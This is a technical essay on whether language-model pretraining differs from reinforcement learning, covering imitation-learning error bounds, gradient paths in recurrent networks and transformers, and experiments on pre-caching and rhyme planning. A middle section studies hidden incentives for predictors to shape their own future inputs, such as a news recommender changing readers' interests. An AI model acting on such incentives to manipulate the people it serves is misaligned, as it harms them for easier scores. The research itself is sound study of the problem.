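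The agent behaves this way because it maximises a fixed reward, not simply because it writes its own text. Suppose the reward for each token were instead the log of the language's probability for that token minus the log of the agent's. The expected total would then reach its maximum, zero, when the agent copied the language exactly. An agent that wrote A and B with the language's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, would earn zero for either token and could earn zero on average afterwards, so a longer horizon would give it no reason to favour B. This reward depends on the agent's own probabilities, as does the reward that turns a one-token policy gradient into log loss.

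### Errors on unfamiliar prefixes

An imperfect model that never trains on its own outputs can perform worse in use, when it has to continue text containing its own mistakes. Researchers studied this problem earlier in imitation learning, where the standard supervised method is behaviour cloning. A car trained on recordings of a careful driver may drift towards the edge of the road, and the recordings contain few examples of steering back from there.

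Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the reward an imitator loses through its mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their result for a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in the same situation. If an imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, its total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the order of H or εH², whichever is smaller. The horizon is squared because the imitator may be unable to recover from a mistake.

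Suppose there are H = 100 steps, each worth one point, and the imitator has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step. If a mistake lost only the point for its own step, the imitator would lose 0.1 points on average. If the imitator earned nothing from its first mistake onwards, it would lose about 4.9 points on average. At 200 steps, the average losses would be 0.2 and 18.8 points, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss when the imitator can't recover.

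DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), addresses this by letting the learner act for itself. The demonstrator then gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. When mistakes are easy to recover from, this can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear. For a language model, people would have to supply the next token at many points in the model's flawed drafts, which would be expensive. DAgger uses no reward, so a system can practise on its own behaviour without reinforcement learning.

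The quadratic term in the bound also scales with the error of the fit, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes, so a perfect imitator has no compounding errors. The practical question is how many demonstrations a learner needs to get close enough to perfect imitation, and whether that number must grow with the length of the task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that log loss can avoid the quadratic growth. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step and assumes that each one could ruin every later step. Minimising the total log loss fits the distribution of complete sequences, and Foster and colleagues measure error over complete sequences too.

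If the demonstrator is deterministic and the environment responds to both in the same way, the imitator follows the demonstrator's path until they first disagree. The chance that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator when acting alone therefore equals the chance that it would have chosen differently somewhere along the demonstrator's own path. The error on recorded sequences already covers the first mistake the imitator would make in use, so moving from recorded sequences to use adds no extra factor of H.

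Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies using n recorded sequences, and the total reward of a sequence lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the horizon. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.015, whether a sequence has ten steps or ten thousand.

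The result requires one of the candidates to match the demonstrator exactly. The complexity of the candidate set, here ln N, must not grow with the length of the task, which is more plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. The total reward must also stay bounded, as it does when each document gets a single pass-or-fail grade. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the length, though still not quadratically.

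Human text usually has several reasonable continuations, so the demonstrator is random. Foster and colleagues show that the worst-case shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n. If every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even for methods that can question the demonstrator during training. If each document instead receives a single bounded grade, the guarantee still doesn't depend on length.

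Their experiments fit the theory better in control tasks than in text. In a simulated walking task, imitators did about equally well at horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In the text task, a small transformer learned to close brackets in the right order by imitating another of the same design, and it fell further short of that demonstrator as the number of symbols to write rose from 10 to 40. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming more complex, and a rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity did rise with length. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the guarantee less useful for long pieces of writing, which are often harder to plan.

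### When the model cannot represent the data

The guarantee assumes that some available model matches the source of the text exactly, which is unrealistic for a model of the whole internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the learned model with the best available one. It measures error by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and limits how far the model's text can fall short of the original's on any quality score between 0 and 1.

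Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, log loss can select a model whose error is larger than the best available error by a factor proportional to the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that replacing log loss with another sum of per-token losses can't remove this factor in the worst case. A method that compares models on complete sequences keeps the factor constant however long the text is, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Their proof about per-token losses uses an extreme example, in which every position has separate parameters and the best available error is only 2⁻ᴴ. It limits what anyone can guarantee for such losses, but doesn't predict how large a transformer's error will be.

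*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of log loss going wrong. Every output token is 0 or 1. When outputs are 100 tokens long, the tokens are fair coin flips for 99% of prompts and all 1s for the remaining 1%. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. When θ is 0, the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 everywhere, which is exactly right for the common prompts and wrong only for the rare ones. When θ is 1, the probability is about 0.525 for the common prompts and 0.73 for the rare ones.

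Log loss is lowest at θ = 1. Moving from 0 to 1 reduces the loss on a rare sequence from 69 to 31 nats, or 0.38 nats per sequence on average, and raises the loss on common sequences by only about 0.12 nats. But training makes the output worse in the 99% of cases that are common, where the model now writes about 52.5 ones per sequence instead of 50. It barely helps in the rest, because the chance of writing a rare sequence correctly is still only about one in 40 trillion.

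The problem in this example arises because log loss accumulates over a long sequence, which lets a rare kind of text dominate the fit. It can't come from the model's mistakes feeding back into its prefix, because no token depends on the tokens before it. Correcting the model on its own outputs, as DAgger does, wouldn't help here. Poor long outputs are therefore not always evidence of compounding mistakes.

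Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient training method for simple models with two possible tokens. Its worst-case factor grows only with the square root of the length. They prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient method restricted to the same models can improve on this rate in general.

Xu and colleagues dispute how to interpret the growth. If KL divergence measures both the learned model's error and the best available error, then training on log loss with enough data comes close to the best at any length, and they attribute the extra factor to the choice of Hellinger distance. The two results are compatible. A guarantee relative to the best available KL divergence is only reassuring when that divergence is small, and in the coin-flip example it is at least 0.31 nats for every θ. Training on log loss there nearly minimizes the divergence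 but still yields a model that produces worse text than θ = 0 would.

### When outputs become training data

Pretraining stops being fully consequence-blind when the model's outputs can affect the text it is later scored on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what readers like, or by changing who reads the site and what they like until clicks are easier to predict. Reinforcement learning normally encourages a system to influence its later inputs, but the designers of a predictor may not want this.

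Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether training responds to it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if training wouldn't teach that behaviour, and revealed if training would, given enough capacity and experience. A seemingly harmless change to the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the loss stays the same.

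In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner must predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later losses. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Gradient descent still didn't push any learner towards this strategy, but learners that happened to use it performed better later, so the outer loop copied them. With large populations, learners often failed the test.

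Another test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past action. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. With a discount factor of 0, or a horizon of one step, the agent should always defect, and agents trained with ordinary REINFORCE almost always did. Here too, adding the outer loop led many agents to cooperate.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed this test without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time with a discount factor of 0. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It credited the current action with a benefit caused by the previous one. A horizon of one in the update rule therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

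Krueger and colleagues tried to remove these effects by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and by a larger amount.

Language models can have a slower feedback loop of this kind, because people publish model-written text and developers may train later models on it. Suppose each new corpus in the small language consists entirely of the previous model's output. If a model starts documents with A with probability q, a fraction q of the documents in the new corpus start with A, and a perfect predictor of that corpus learns q again. This holds for any q, so accurate prediction no longer determines what the model should output. This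 is a simple version of a problem janus raises, that it isn't clear what a model predicting itself should output.

Selection can push this model towards predictable text, though retraining alone doesn't. The expected loss on the model's own corpus is 1.09 nats when q is 0.6, 0.82 when q is 0.3, and 0 when q is 0 and every document is BB. If developers ran several such models in parallel and kept those with the lowest loss on the later corpora each had produced, they would select for models that made text easier to predict. Comparing all the models on the same human documents would remove that advantage. Including human text in the corpus also helps by raising q again. If half of every new corpus is human text, retraining moves q from 0.3 to 0.45, then to 0.525, and on towards 0.6.

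Training a model on its own text can leave the effects of its outputs out of the update, as long as nothing links an output to a later score. Selecting among models creates such a link, and filtering a model's outputs before training on them can too.

It is harder to test a finished language model for consequence-blindness than to test a learning algorithm. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a later post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, argues that pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model but might not, for instance because the model imitates people who plan ahead. The post proposes fine-tuning a model on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0 and checking whether it cooperates. A commenter objected that cooperation might only show that the model was simulating a far-sighted character. One suggested solution is to run the test on material far from the training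 text, perhaps in an invented language, where imitation would be a less likely explanation.

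## Where the gradient travels: recurrence, attention and sampled tokens

Under teacher forcing, a model's predictions don't change the text that follows. Training can still change what the model computes at one position to improve its predictions at later ones, because backpropagation follows the network's internal connections from each loss back to earlier positions. Reinforcement learning on a language model uses the same connections, so we can't use them alone to distinguish it from next-token prediction.

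### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, which is a list of numbers, from each step to the next. In a very small example, the state is a single number, and each new state is half the last state plus the new input:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = 0.5h₁ + x₂

h₃ = 0.5h₂ + x₃ = 0.25h₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃

The third state depends on the first with weight 0.25. That is 0.5 × 0.5, with one factor for each step between them.

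Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, so the states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the third state should have been 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to h₃ is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Multiplying by 0.5 at each step back gives −0.375 for h₂ and −0.1875 for h₁. The minus signs mean that raising any of these states would lower the loss.

Training adjusts the weight w, here 0.5, rather than the states. The network used w twice, so the derivative has two contributions. At step 3, w multiplied h₂, which contributes −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. At step 2, w multiplied h₁, which contributes −0.375 × 1 = −0.375. The total is −0.75, whereas a method that used only step 3 gives half of that. Because the derivative is negative, the optimiser raises w.

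Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure as unrolling the network into a deep one, with a copy for each time step, and applying ordinary backpropagation to the result. For the loss Lₜ at step t and parameters θ, the gradient is

∂Lₜ/∂θ = Σₖ (∂Lₜ/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂hₖ) · (∂⁺hₖ/∂θ), for k from 1 to t

The last factor is the immediate effect of the parameters on state k, holding the previous state fixed. The middle factor carries the error back from step t to step k, and is a product of one derivative per step:

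∂hₜ/∂hₖ = (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) · (∂hₜ₋₁/∂hₜ₋₂) · … · (∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ)

Long products of this kind tend to shrink or grow quickly. Ten factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001, and ten factors of 1.5 to about 58. The network can't learn that an early input matters much later if the product vanishes. An exploding product can make a single update wreck the parameters, so Pascanu and colleagues propose scaling the gradient down whenever its size passes a threshold.

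*Recurrent neural networks* (2024) explicitly distinguishes the two errors each state receives when every step has a loss, one from its own loss and another through the states after it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors from the three losses, the total for the first state in the example is e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃. This has the same form as a return with a discount factor of 0.5, but it adds up derivatives, which show how to change the state, rather than rewards, which show only how well things went. The 0.5 is also a weight that training can change, whereas a designer chooses a discount factor.

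### The same path in a transformer

A transformer processes every position through a stack of layers instead of passing a single state from step to step. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average for each position, using vectors from that position and earlier ones and weights that add up to 1. If position 1 has a weight of 0.25 in the average for position 3, a small change in the vector at position 1 changes that average by a quarter as much. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same 0.25 on the way back. The weights also depend on what the network computed at both positions, so the gradient travels back through them too.

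Distance matters less with attention than in a recurrent network. If position 100 gives position 1 a weight of 0.25, the factor along that connection is still 0.25. The small recurrent network would multiply 99 factors of 0.5, leaving about 10⁻³⁰.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write out the whole gradient by imagining that each position i has its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ. The loss at position j, written ℓⱼ, then depends on the copies at positions 1 to j. Real transformers use the same parameters everywhere, so the gradient is the sum over all the copies:

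∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, for j from i to n

For a text with three predictions, the terms form a triangle:

| Parameters used at | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | own prediction | later prediction | later prediction |
| Position 2 | none | own prediction | later prediction |
| Position 3 | none | none | own prediction |

The diagonal terms adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The off-diagonal terms adjust it to improve later predictions. They are the part of the training signal that encourages pre-caching, which means computing something early because it will help later. A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 diagonal terms and 499,500 off-diagonal terms, though many of the off-diagonal terms may be close to zero.

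These terms are consistent with the claim that each prediction is an episode one token long. Adding up the column for loss 3 gives the gradient of a single prediction with respect to all the computation behind it, including the computation at positions 1 and 2. In the one-token view, all of that computation belongs to the policy for the third prefix. The same update can also be summed by row. The row for position 1 shows how one computation affects three predictions, so trade-offs between them can arise there.

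Some computations receive no gradient from losses at later positions. The last layer's output at a position goes only to the prediction made there, so training adjusts it only for that prediction, as in Oesterheld's example with the Fibonacci numbers.

Wilson Wu and colleagues also define myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. Computation at later positions can still use earlier results, but the losses there no longer adjust how the network produces those results. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, myopic training reaches a model whose computation at each position is the best available for the current prediction, given the earlier results. The myopia gap is the extra loss of such a model.

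### Where the path stops

Backpropagation works only through known functions that are continuous and differentiable. Werbos calls this the method's one serious constraint in *Backpropagation Through Time* (1990). Tokens interrupt the gradient's path in both pretraining and generation, but for different reasons.

In pretraining, the tokens are data, so their derivatives with respect to the parameters are zero. The gradient is still complete, because the model's predictions don't affect its input.

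In generation, the model's output affects everything after it, but backpropagation can't measure the effect. To continue "So long and thanks for" in the four-word example, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "all" if the number is below 0.44 and "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77. Raising the probability of "all" to 0.45 changes nothing if the number is 0.3, but switches the word from "the" to "all" if the number is 0.445. Because the chosen word either stays the same or switches, its derivative is zero wherever the derivative exists. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) therefore treats the gradient of any sampling operation as zero.

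The average reward still changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. In the language with three documents, suppose a policy writes A first with probability q, follows the language's probabilities for the second token, and receives a reward of 1 if the document ends in B. Its average reward is 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q. The derivative with respect to q is −0.5, so writing A less often would raise the average reward.

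A policy gradient estimates this number without differentiating the choice. It takes the derivative of the log-probability of the first token, which is 1/q for A and −1/(1 − q) for B, and multiplies it by the return. With q at 0.6:

| Document | Probability | Derivative of log-probability | Return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| BB | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

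The average product is 0.3 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.5, which exactly matches the derivative. Any single sample is an unreliable estimate, though, and AB even pushes q in the wrong direction because the document happened to end well. The standard deviation of the products is 1.76, more than three times the size of the derivative. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7, the average return, reduces the standard deviation to 0.68 and leaves the average at −0.5.

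### Score-function and pathwise estimators

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes both this technique and one that does differentiate through a random choice. Statisticians call the derivative of a log-probability the score function, so an estimator that multiplies it by a reward or loss, as REINFORCE does, is a score-function estimator. The alternative, a pathwise estimator, rewrites the random quantity as a smooth function of the parameters and some separate noise.

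Suppose an action is a number a = μ + z, where μ is a parameter currently set to 1 and z is standard normal noise. The reward is −(a − 3)², so the average reward is highest at μ = 3, and its derivative with respect to μ is currently 4. If z is 0.5, the action is 1.5. The pathwise estimate of the derivative is the slope of the reward at that action, −2 × (1.5 − 3) = 3, so a gradient step would correctly increase μ. The score-function estimate is the reward times the derivative of the log-probability, −2.25 × 0.5 = −1.125, which has the wrong sign.

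Both estimators average 4 over many draws, but the score-function estimator has a standard deviation of 9.3, compared with 2 for the other. It therefore needs about 22 times as many samples for the same accuracy, or about 10 times as many with the average reward as a baseline. It can't use the slope, so it estimates the direction by comparing the rewards of different actions.

The score-function estimator needs only the reward's value, so it works with discrete actions and with rewards that jump, such as a checker's pass or fail. The pathwise estimator needs the reward's derivatives and can become very noisy when the reward changes sharply. Schulman and colleagues show that both fit into one formula for networks that mix smooth calculations with random choices. Each random choice contributes the gradient of its log-probability times the losses it influences, and each smooth path from the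 parameters to a loss contributes an ordinary derivative.

In text generation, sampling tokens blocks the gradient from the reward to the policy, even if the reward is differentiable. A reward model is usually a neural network, so it has derivatives with respect to its numerical inputs, but those inputs depend on the policy only through the sampled tokens, which are discrete. One workaround, the straight-through gradient, uses the sampled token in the forward calculation and the derivatives of the probabilities in the backward one. This mismatch biases the gradient. Researchers are still looking for better approximations, as in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

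### Differentiating through a model of the environment

With continuous actions, backpropagation can go through the environment too. Suppose a heater's output can take any value, and after each hour a room keeps 90% of its warmth above the outdoor temperature and gains the heat a that the controller supplied. The warmth after two hours is then

T₂ = 0.81T₀ + 0.9a₀ + a₁

This is also a recurrent system, with the room's state in place of the network's. If the room ends up 5 degrees too cold and the reward is minus half the squared error, the derivative of the reward is 5 with respect to T₂ and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with respect to the first action. Backpropagation has assigned credit to the first action for its later effect without anyone trying a different heater setting.

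Backpropagating through an environment requires knowing how it responds to small changes, and a real environment doesn't supply those derivatives. In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to predict the next state and used its derivatives instead. They handled randomness by writing both the policy and the environment as smooth functions of noise. They took the states from real experience rather than from the network's predictions, so that prediction errors wouldn't accumulate. Errors in the derivatives can still compound, because the method multiplies the derivatives together.

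Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*, trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences from a learned model. It sends gradients back through the imagined states and actions, and a value function estimates the reward beyond the last imagined step. On 20 simulated control tasks with image inputs, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million environment steps, while the best agent without a learned model averaged 786 after 100 million.

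Later versions of Dreamer moved away from this. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tried both REINFORCE and straight-through gradients. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, where the actions are discrete, while backpropagation through the model worked substantially better for continuous control. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses REINFORCE for both. The fourth, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), raises the log-probability of imagined actions that turned out better than the value function predicted and lowers it for the rest. All four versions learn from imagined futures, so an agent can do this without differentiating through them.

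Backpropagation through a learned model remains competitive in robotics. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot's controller to copy recorded human movements by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps. After 3 hours of training on one processor, the controller failed on 25 of 129,514 movements. An earlier controller, trained for a week on 128 processors with the policy gradient method PPO, failed on 179. The two runs also differed in other ways, including *SuperMimic*'s faster imagined practice and the model of processor. In a more direct test, with PPO running inside the same learned model, backpropagation matched PPO's best return with about 64 times fewer imagined steps.

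The method's gradients can be inaccurate when forces change abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) describes earlier work that traced gradient errors to such contacts and shortened the horizon in response. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that where the learned model is wrong, its gradients can train the policy to act in ways that succeed only inside the model.

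### Credit for computations and credit for choices

Some systems need credit assignment for both continuous computations and discrete choices. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) built a recurrent network that reads and writes on tapes to solve small tasks such as reversing a sequence. They used REINFORCE to train its discrete moves left or right along a tape, and backpropagation to train the continuous values it writes in memory.

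Both methods had the same objective, the log-probability of the correct output symbols. A move to the right place on the tape received credit because it made a later symbol easier to predict. Log loss can therefore act as the reward for a reinforcement learner when the learner's choices determine what it sees before it predicts, but in ordinary pretraining the document determines this.

Reinforcement learning on a transformer combines both kinds of credit. With the same imaginary copies of the parameters, its update is

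Σᵢ Σⱼ Gⱼ ∇θᵢ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ), for j from i to n

Replacing the sampled tokens with tokens from a document and setting every return Gⱼ to 1 turns this into the pretraining update. The gradient takes the same attention paths in both cases. If a sampled solution to a math problem passes the checker, the update makes its tenth token more likely, whether or not that token helped. It also adjusts the computation at the tenth position to make the fiftieth token more likely, just as pretraining on the same solution would.

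Reinforcement learning has been combined with backpropagation since REINFORCE. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) derived the version of REINFORCE for multi-step episodes by unfolding a network in time, and showed how to integrate the method with backpropagation. Backpropagation through time is the conventional way to train policies with memory, according to *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) instead uses an algorithm that carries the derivatives forward as the agent acts, so it doesn't need to store the past and work backwards.

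Backpropagation through time is therefore a poor way to distinguish prediction from reinforcement learning. Gradients cross time steps within a network only when the network reuses its earlier computations. A transformer reuses them under either kind of training. If a predictor instead processes the last five tokens from scratch at every position, the gradient from its loss at one position never reaches the computations at earlier positions. A thermostat policy that receives only the current temperature also has no memory to backpropagate through, but REINFORCE can still credit its decision to switch on the heater when the room is warm an hour later.

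It is more informative to ask which parts of the system the gradient passes through:

| Training method | Through activations | Through sampled actions | Through the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a transformer | Yes, from later losses to earlier positions | No: the tokens are data | No: the text is fixed |
| Policy gradient on a language model | Yes, from the log-probability of each token | No: the return weights the log-probability instead | No: the reward enters as a number |
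| Differentiation through a learned model | Yes | Yes, usually for continuous actions | Yes, through the model's derivatives |

The last two methods can both credit an action for changing what happens later, one through returns and the other through derivatives. In pretraining, neither returns nor derivatives link a predicted token to later text.

The broad view, which counts internal steps such as forming a representation as actions, offers a better argument for calling pretraining reinforcement learning than the one about one-token episodes. On that view, a transformer acts at each position by storing results that later positions can read, its rewards are the later log-probabilities, and its horizon extends to the end of the document. The gradient passes through those actions much as it does in the first Dreamer. This describes the off-diagonal terms well. But the stored results can affect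 only the model's own later predictions, so training can teach the model to prepare for a difficult passage but gives it no credit for making the passage easier.

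## Evidence that trained predictors prepare for later tokens

The gradient from later losses can train a transformer to pre-cache, which means computing something early because it will help later. Experiments have to determine how much this happens in practice. A transformer's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position, carry information about tokens that come later. Wilson Wu and colleagues give pre-caching and what they call breadcrumbs as two possible explanations.

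Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the current prediction and that happen to be useful later too. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model predicts the word after "is" better if it has already worked out "accountant", because "accountant" takes "an" rather than "a". The result is a breadcrumb because it is still available one position later, when the model predicts the noun. If the model had worked out "accountant" at "records", where the next word is easy to guess without it, that would be pre-caching.

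Both involve looking ahead, but only pre-caching needs a gradient from later losses. Pre-caching is therefore more relevant to a comparison with reinforcement learning, which also adjusts what happens at one step according to results at later steps.

### Cutting the gradient

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing normal training with myopic training, which cuts the gradient from later losses to earlier positions. In a model trained with this cut, any information at earlier positions that helps later predictions is a breadcrumb. The extra loss caused by the cut, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

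They began with an artificial task that makes pre-caching worthwhile. At step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is just xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of 10xₙ is useless at step n but may be needed at any of the next ten steps. A two-layer network can compute each sine in its first layer when the number arrives, then add up ten stored sines in its second. Without stored sines, the second layer would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

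| Probability that the switch is on | Loss, gradient cut | Loss, normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

These losses are divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, and the models with the cut did little better. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later step will use a given sine, but the normally trained network still learned to compute it. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that recovered sin(10xₙ) from the first layer's output at step n. The regression couldn't have computed the sine from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

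The result was much weaker for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which has 124 million parameters. They trained their networks on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens.

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Gradient cut | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05, and the model with the cut kept 1.93 of this reduction, or about 94%. Most of what later positions used was therefore computed for earlier predictions anyway.

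A small gap could hide a lot of pre-caching if the normal model lost accuracy at some positions and gained about as much at others. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another network that took its earlier hidden states from the finished normal model and only had to make the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the normal model's loss by only about 0.02. The gap also varied with position. On text sampled from a collection of books, the model with the cut did slightly better near the start, where there is little earlier text to use, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

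Wu and colleagues tested whether model size matters by further training the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with and without the cut. The models had between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because the Pythia models had already been through normal pretraining, so some of the extra loss could come from changing the training method partway. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, too short to test whether models prepare for something a page away.

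Researchers at the AI company Conjecture had already seen the same trend in informal experiments. They trained four normal transformers and four with the gradient cut, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Cutting the gradient reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more at larger sizes. They published no numbers and warned readers not to treat the result as strong evidence.

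These are early results on models that are tiny by 2026 standards. They suggest that pre-caching happens and that it matters little in small models and more in larger ones, but they don't show how far this trend continues. Studies of larger models have mostly examined already trained networks instead of training new ones with the cut.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word several tokens back, and a good line has to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that make the later one fit.

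In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such representations in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit". A feature here is a component of the hidden states that stands for a recognisable concept. When they suppressed these features, Haiku instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

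The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is the most interesting result because it means the planned ending affected the words before it. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the study covers only a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat it because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters.

Maar and colleagues tried a simpler intervention, called steering, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they took the average hidden state at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick". They added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote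 "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the old one. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to set the rhyme, so the remaining words of the second line must have helped predict it.

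Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60% of the time and switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time under steering. But the words it wrote under steering made it no more likely to reach the new rhyme than its original words did. Their test may be too strict to detect a small effect, because the steering stayed on and the first line stayed in view. Both strongly influenced the model's choice of rhyme, whatever the middle of the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed both influences.

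Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence over a shorter distance, using sentences like the one about the accountant. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely. This lookahead helps with the very next token, so training with the gradient cut would favor it too, and it is not evidence of pre-caching.

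The same complication applies to rhymes, though less strongly. A poet who intends to end on "rabbit" is more likely to write "like a starving" first, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will predict the middle of the line better. We would therefore expect backward planning from a model that accurately predicts text by people who plan, even if its training doesn't reward it for making its own later words easier to predict. We would need a gradient-cutting experiment to determine how much of a model's early work on a rhyme is pre-caching and how much helps with the next few words anyway.

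### Whether the model uses the information

Many studies of lookahead rely on probes, which are small models trained to predict something, such as a later token, from another model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model only needs to add two each time.

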